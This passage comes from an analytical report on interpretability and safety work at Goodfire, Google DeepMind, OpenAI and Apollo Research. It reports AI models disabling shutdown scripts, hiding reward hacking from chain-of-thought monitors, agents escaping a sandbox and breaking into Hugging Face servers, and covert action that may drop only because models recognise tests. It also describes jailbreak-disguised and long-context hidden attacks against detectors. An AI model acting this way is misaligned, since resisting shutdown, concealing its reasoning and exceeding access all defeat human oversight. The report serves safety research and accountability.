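The details differed from the known mechanism. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found adjust to the starting year, so they promote different answers for 1711 and 1790. Goodfire's feature promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year, and would support "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature worked only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. The researchers had selected their features using only the prompt about 1711, which may explain part of the difference. The transcoder may also divide the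 computation into pieces that differ from the model's own, a concern that the toy-model experiments raised.

Goodfire reasonably regards the result as a successful replication with some unexplained differences. It shows that another group can build the tools and find meaningful features with them. It is weaker evidence that a graph describes the model's real mechanism. Goodfire is also not fully independent of Anthropic, which has invested in it.

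Replications on GPT-2 can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude. Readers can explore the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't produce graphs for new prompts or repeat the interventions, because the model's weights are private. They also can't check the claim that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, since the researchers themselves judged what counted as satisfying. Readers of the system cards likewise have to trust Anthropic's choice of features, labels and examples. Outside reviews help only to a limited extent. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was carried out for the nonprofit evaluator METR, although the company removed nothing.

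## Google DeepMind: public tools and a change of research direction

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, publishes a family of open-weight models called Gemma, and its interpretability team makes free tools for studying them. These models are smaller than Google's Gemini models, which outsiders cannot look inside, just as they cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude.

The company's safety researchers work on two broad dangers: misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both. The interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, works mainly on loss of control. For years it hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now describes its priority as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people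 at most intellectual work, "goes well". It no longer thinks this requires complete understanding of the networks.

### Gemma Scope and what it would cost to make

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. The autoencoders cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

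Few universities could have made Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind estimated that it used more than a fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. On rented Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, that much computing would take about 44,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $110,000 at $2.50 an hour. Storing the activations at 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost more, about $450,000 a month, which exceeds Schmidt Sciences' average grant of roughly $370,000. A university could recompute the activations whenever it needed them instead of storing them, but it would have to run the language model many more times. These estimates leave out salaries and failed runs.

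Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders, including the cross-layer kind that Anthropic uses for circuit tracing. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it. Storing that much would cost about $2.2 million a month at the same storage price.

Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, outside researchers whom Google DeepMind staff supervised through the MATS training programme, used the first collection to find features that respond to whether Gemma knows anything about a person or thing in the prompt. Changing these features could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. The circuit-tracer library can draw attribution graphs with Gemma Scope's transcoders, so its users do not have to train their own.

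Other researchers used Gemma Scope to test whether sparse autoencoders are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared classifiers built from autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage for the features. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative. Two of the paper's five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, work at Google DeepMind, where their team was reaching a similar conclusion.

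### Looking for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods could not, in this case detecting harmful user requests. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

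The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They also put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. They then tested the probes on another 3,850 examples, with requests from other datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

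The researchers trained several kinds of probe on activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

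Another comparison suggests that the autoencoders lose some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones. Accidental patterns could also have their own features, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not necessarily keep it from relying on them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It was also limited because the linear probe was nearly perfect, so no other method could have beaten it by a meaningful amount.

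The autoencoders also helped the researchers train the linear probe. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues found such patterns with simpler methods.

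Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority because other groups had also reported disappointing results, on removing knowledge from models and on steering. They did not consider their one result enough by itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports their doubts with tests on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they did well on the usual measure of quality, reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

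### Pragmatic interpretability

The team's leader writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that he learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was working to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. The team made progress once it asked what it could do with autoencoders. It found that they are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want.

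The team turned this lesson into a general programme in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The programme's first rule is to start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and suits the skills of interpretability researchers. The team calls such a goal a "North Star". One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test.

The second rule is to measure progress on a proxy task, a related problem with a checkable result in a current model, because nobody can yet study the future models in question. The team's main example is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of alignment tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time, up from 0%. The best suppression method used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

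A proxy task can also be misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and miss a model that lies more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether success on the task still counts as progress towards the larger goal.

The third rule is to try the simplest method first. The team followed it when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was working through maths problems when it received a warning that the computer would soon shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions: finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority,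 the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

This was good evidence about that model in that situation. But the nonprofit Palisade Research later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind could not investigate why, because those models are closed.

Researchers may still follow their curiosity under the programme, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks. They should then find a task that tests what they think they have learned, or move on.

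### What might be lost

Critics of the programme worry that work judged by its immediate usefulness will stop producing understanding. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in a reply to the announcement that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them.

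*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford University, gives more recent examples. Researchers studying how language models continue repeated sequences discovered parts called induction heads, and the discovery later helped others design better models of a different type. A proxy task chosen at the start would probably not have measured that benefit.

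*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. It argues that a method can help researchers understand a model without improving a safety measure, or the reverse. If a project survives only when it beats simple alternatives, researchers do the extra work of dealing with a model's internals but never get the time to understand them. The essay recommends choosing one of the two aims.

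The team had anticipated much of this. It accepted that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs, said that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do, and wanted part of the field to continue with it. But it argued that most interpretability researchers already preferred curiosity-driven work, so the next person to join the field was likely to achieve more with a practical problem. The team admitted that it was hard to tell how crowded the more ambitious work was.

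It also argues that a proxy task can still involve understanding the model. In one exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. Success is clearly measurable and requires learning something about the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes another way to combine measurement with understanding, in which a system learns to turn activations into a short list of concepts and must then predict the model's behaviour from that list.

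This answers the claim that the two aims cannot be combined, but the two-week limit is harder to defend. The announcement describes a project, supervised by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant. The researchers explored for a month or two without a precise goal before they found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task. It attributes such successes to Lindsey's judgement and his early access to new models, and says most researchers have neither. Even if that is true, Google DeepMind's researchers do have early access to new models, so the limit is least justified at the lab that proposed it.

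The team also denies that it changed direction to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its work. Researchers outside the AI companies have made similar arguments, which makes the team's account more believable. Still, the team favours methods that need few resources and work on current models, which are also the easiest for a company to use in its products.

### Probes in Gemini

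Google has since used one of these methods, probing, in a product. It wants to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks, but having a second language model read every prompt could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe developing such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Joshua Engels had also worked on the MIT study of sparse autoencoders.

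The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects, and an attacker can hide a short harmful request among them. A simple probe scores each token and takes the average. If ten tokens of a harmful request score +9 each and a million tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe does not flag the request.

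The new probe takes an average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the learned attention weight on that token. The full probe has ten sets of scores and weights. In the example, the run that contains the harmful request scores 9, however much code surrounds it. Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they offer more chances for one. One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

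The table compares the new probe with some alternatives. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

| Detector | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed attacks, rewritten | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
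| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| New probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Simple averaging probe | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

When trained only on shorter prompts, the simple probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, while the new one missed 3%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, designed a probe that did about as well as the researchers' own.

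The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes all the detectors look better than they would to someone worried mainly about attacks. This weighting makes sense for a service in which almost every user is harmless, but a detector with an error of 2.64% can still miss 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their probe "outperforms all LLMs", but its weighted error was 2.50%, worse than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The results fit better with their more careful statement that the best probes are comparable to these models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

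The best-performing system used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

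Google now uses probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. This is a success for the simple methods that the team recommends, and few interpretability projects have got as far. It also illustrates the critics' point, because the researchers learned a lot about how to build a detector but little about how Gemini represents a cyberattack. The probes also do little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge.

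### A penalty in the wrong place

The shutdown investigation depended on Gemini's chain of thought being informative. In October 2026, Google reported a training mistake that shows how easily developers can damage this source of evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during training.

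A model can avoid such a penalty and still earn a high score by taking the shortcut without writing about it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

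These figures measure different things. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention fell only from 888 to about 801. So the 61% fall is mostly a change in vocabulary or in how often the subject came up, and the model still mentioned most shortcuts in its reasoning. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

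Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google did not use the affected run for any released model. The run was also small, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full training run. Cheng also reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make this kind of concealment easier.

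Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other researchers had already shown in deliberate experiments that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions. Only a developer could show that this had happened by accident in its own training, because the evidence is in its internal records of what the model wrote and how training scored it. Outsiders learned of the mistake because Google chose to publish it, and they cannot tell how many similar mistakes have gone unreported or unnoticed. They could, however, apply the same penalty to a Gemma 3 model and use Gemma Scope 2 to check whether its activations still reveal shortcuts it no longer writes about.

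## OpenAI: the Superalignment team and what replaced it

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with a stated share of the company's computing power and a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. These terms gave outsiders a clear standard to judge OpenAI by. The company dissolved the team after ten months.

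Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In the founding announcement, OpenAI said it had no way to control a superintelligent AI, because methods such as RLHF depend on people being able to judge a model's work. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of computing power to expand that research. As a final test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them.

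OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. It also planned to share the results widely, and saw helping to make other companies' models safe as part of the work.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superhuman model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a weak model supervise a stronger one as a substitute. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could perform with accurate supervision, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels.

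The result is a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model taught by weak} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60, the strong model scores 75 when the weak one teaches it, and the strong model scores 80 when it learns from true labels. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{75 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.75$$

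A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The score is unstable when the two models perform similarly. If the weak model scored 78 in this example, a change of one point in the student's score would move the PGR by 0.5. Calculating PGR also requires true labels, which nobody will have for tasks that people can't judge. Researchers can therefore use it to develop a method, but not to confirm that the method worked on a superhuman model.

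A strong model may outperform its teacher because it already learned a lot about the task in its original training, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do. The danger is that it learns to predict the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family whose original training differed in computing power by a factor of up to ten million. The table gives PGR as a percentage.

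| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
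| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the answers without the preference labels, though a large gap remained |

The confidence loss rewards the strong model for trusting its own judgement. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,\ \text{weak label}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p,\ \text{own best guess})$$

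Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to "true", and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the target answer. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 but the weak label is "false". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability towards 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the total penalty is lowest at a probability of 0.75, so the model becomes less confident but still answers "true".

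This works well if the strong model is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. But the same term would preserve the model's confident mistakes, or a goal that its supervisors were trying to correct. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss slightly reduced the performance of smaller student models, and they recommended none of their methods for practical use.

The poor result on ChatGPT answers matters most for alignment because the reward model in RLHF has to predict people's preferences. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models. *The Capabilities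 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, supports part of this account. It attributes the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

The real problem may also be harder than the experiment. The larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, perhaps because one model's mistakes are difficult for another to predict. A superhuman model will have been trained on much human writing and may imitate human mistakes much more easily. The GPT-4 models' original training also included human-level answers to similar tasks, but no comparable collection of superhuman answers exists.

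OpenAI published code for the experiment, so other researchers can run it on any pair of open-weight models. But they can't repeat the test on ChatGPT answers, which gave the result that counts most against RLHF, because the preference data belongs to OpenAI.

### Ten million dollars for outside researchers

OpenAI also offered money for research outside the company through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems). Eric Schmidt, who later invested in Goodfire, was a partner in the programme. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

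One grant went to a group in Oxford's engineering department that included Philip Torr, Ani Calinescu, Christian Schroeder de Witt and a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%. Demand far exceeded the money available, since the fund could have paid for only 100 projects even if every grant had been the minimum size.

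A grant programme is fairly easy to check because the total is in dollars and universities can confirm what they received. Oxford announced its award in November 2024, six months after OpenAI dissolved the team named on the grant. OpenAI's promise of computing power had no outside recipients who could confirm that it was kept.

### The missing computing power

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month.

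Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported, citing six sources, that the team never received close to 20%. It received a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets, even though its total remained far below the promised level. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

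The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team still published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but one source said it could not pursue its more ambitious ideas.

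OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep improving as models became more powerful. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams later moved towards current models too, though they gave different reasons.

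Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name. Together, these accounts are strong evidence that the team was short of computing power. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. The table applies them to a hypothetical company whose July 2023 computing power would provide 100 units a year. For the last reading, it assumes 1 unit in each of the first three years.

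| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Due by May 2024, after ten months | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 16.7 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 5 units | 4.2 units | 20 units |
| 1% a year at first, most of it in the last year | 1 unit | 0.8 units | 20 units |

If the team had received 4 units by May 2024, it would have been about on schedule under the 5% reading and more than 12 units short under the most generous one. The reporting rules out the most generous reading but not necessarily the others.

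The wording gave OpenAI more leeway. OpenAI did not state in the announcement how much computing power it had secured, and "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would be less than 7% of the total if OpenAI's computing power later tripled. The computing power was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work outside the Superalignment team. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be keeping the promise long after it had dissolved the team.

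Only OpenAI's allocation records could settle this, and people who knew their contents risked losing money if they talked. The company's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised it, and some of Kahn's sources feared losing theirs. Altman said that he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the agreements.

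More safety staff left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. His numbers are a critic's estimate, but they cover more than one team, so the losses were not limited to Superalignment.

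### The teams that came after

OpenAI did not set up another team with the same goal, deadline and budget. In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team with a different purpose, led by Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that purpose as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's own description, quoted by Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, was closer to technical alignment and referred to systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI disbanded the seven-person team in early 2026, moved its members to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

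Larger groups did most of the technical work. Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024, responsible for model alignment and tests of dangerous abilities. Mia Glaese was vice president of research and head of alignment. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research by putting the safety teams under Glaese, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

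Mark Chen, the chief research officer, justified the merger by saying that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). WIRED reported that he also told staff OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. There is a good case for involving the safety team earlier, because a team that sees a model only shortly before its release can do little except delay it. But the merger makes one executive responsible both for research progress and for raising objections to it.

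The status of another group, Preparedness, is in dispute. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping to make biological weapons, and designed protections against them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. In both accounts, different leaders are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether this still amounts to one team. Outsiders haven't seen OpenAI's organisation chart, so they can't easily judge.

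The reorganisation came at a bad time. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal among that summer's departures. The company was preparing to go public, and Brockman wanted new leaders who could win business customers from Anthropic. Such frequent changes of leadership make it hard to pursue a four-year research plan, though none of this proves that the alignment research got worse.

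### Building a model with fewer connections

OpenAI's interpretability researchers nevertheless produced a substantial result in November 2025. Like Guide Labs, they tried to train a model that would be easier to explain from the start. Dan Mossing led the mechanistic interpretability team, according to MIT Technology Review, as quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025).

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to many others, which makes it hard to isolate the part that performs a given task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the others to zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method removes connections from the model itself.

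The researchers then gave the models simple, hand-made tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. They removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model's error on the task at a target of 0.15, and fixed each removed part at its average value. The researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, report that the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar ability to predict text.

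OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how the model performs one task, closing quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, so the model predicts the matching mark. The researchers found that this circuit still works when they remove the rest of the model, and that the model fails at the task without it.

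This circuit is a more complete explanation than one of Anthropic's attribution graphs, which describes a single prompt and relies on a substitute for parts of the model. The circuit covers the whole task and consists of the model's own neurons and connections. But the model it explains is much further from a commercial one. Closing a quotation is far simpler than deciding whether to deceive a user, and models lose ability as their weights become sparser. Making sparse models larger improves the balance between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits this clear beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

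Leo Gao, who had also worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, wrote a forum post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In it, he describes the models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and says OpenAI will probably never train frontier models this way directly. The team has tried linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones, with preliminary results. Until that works on a large model, the method is mainly useful for studying how circuits can work, and OpenAI can't use it to explain why its agents broke into Hugging Face.

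### Another 20%, and three dismissals

By August 2026, OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

This figure is easy to confuse with the 2023 promise. Heath (2026) explains in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the 20% applies only to the work the system covers, not to everything OpenAI runs internally. If the system covered 30% of internal work, for example, it would add 6% to the total, and if it covered 5%, it would add 1%. Altman also told Heath, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring. That statement gave no amount, so it is even harder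 to check than the 2023 promise.

The pause is better evidence of a change in priorities. A company that stops a large training run loses time to its competitors, and OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring. But a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of how much computing power OpenAI's alignment researchers will have next year.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking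 to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who leak secrets, but OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether these three leaked any. The researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. If they are right, staff will be less likely to tell the public about broken promises, as they did in 2024 about the missing computing power.

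A promise that did not depend on such disclosures would specify an amount in chip-hours for each year, define which projects count, and let an outside auditor compare the figures with the company's allocation records. It would also specify what happens to the unused share if the company dissolves the team. OpenAI could keep the amounts confidential and publish only the auditor's finding. Chan reports that the three researchers urged OpenAI in their letter to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, but monitoring safety is different from auditing a research budget.

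## Independent evaluators inside the companies: Apollo Research, METR and others

OpenAI began admitting outside safety monitors in November 2026. Most of them had already tested AI companies' models from outside, on terms the companies set. Such terms influence what evaluators find and publish.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists the group's work on 18 model releases since August 2024, 13 of them from OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, Apollo would lose most of this work.

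### Training a model not to act covertly

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training can stop a model from acting covertly. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. The researchers counted covert actions because they are easier to observe than scheming itself, since identifying scheming would require evidence about the model's goals.

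They applied a method called deliberative alignment to two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They wrote principles that forbid covert action and strategic deception, then trained the models to recall and reason about these principles before acting. To check whether the training carried over to new situations, they used 26 sets of unfamiliar tests. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's runs and from 8.7% to 0.3% of o4-mini's.

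This result is hard to interpret because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 35% of the tests, it acts covertly in 13% of all tests. If training raises the share it recognises to 98%, that rate falls to 0.4%, even though the model still acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real.

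Nobody has shown that this happened to o3, but recognising a test does affect how a model behaves. Apollo's chief executive reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. The training may well have made the models more honest, but a thirtyfold reduction in covert behaviour during tests does not imply an equal reduction in ordinary use.

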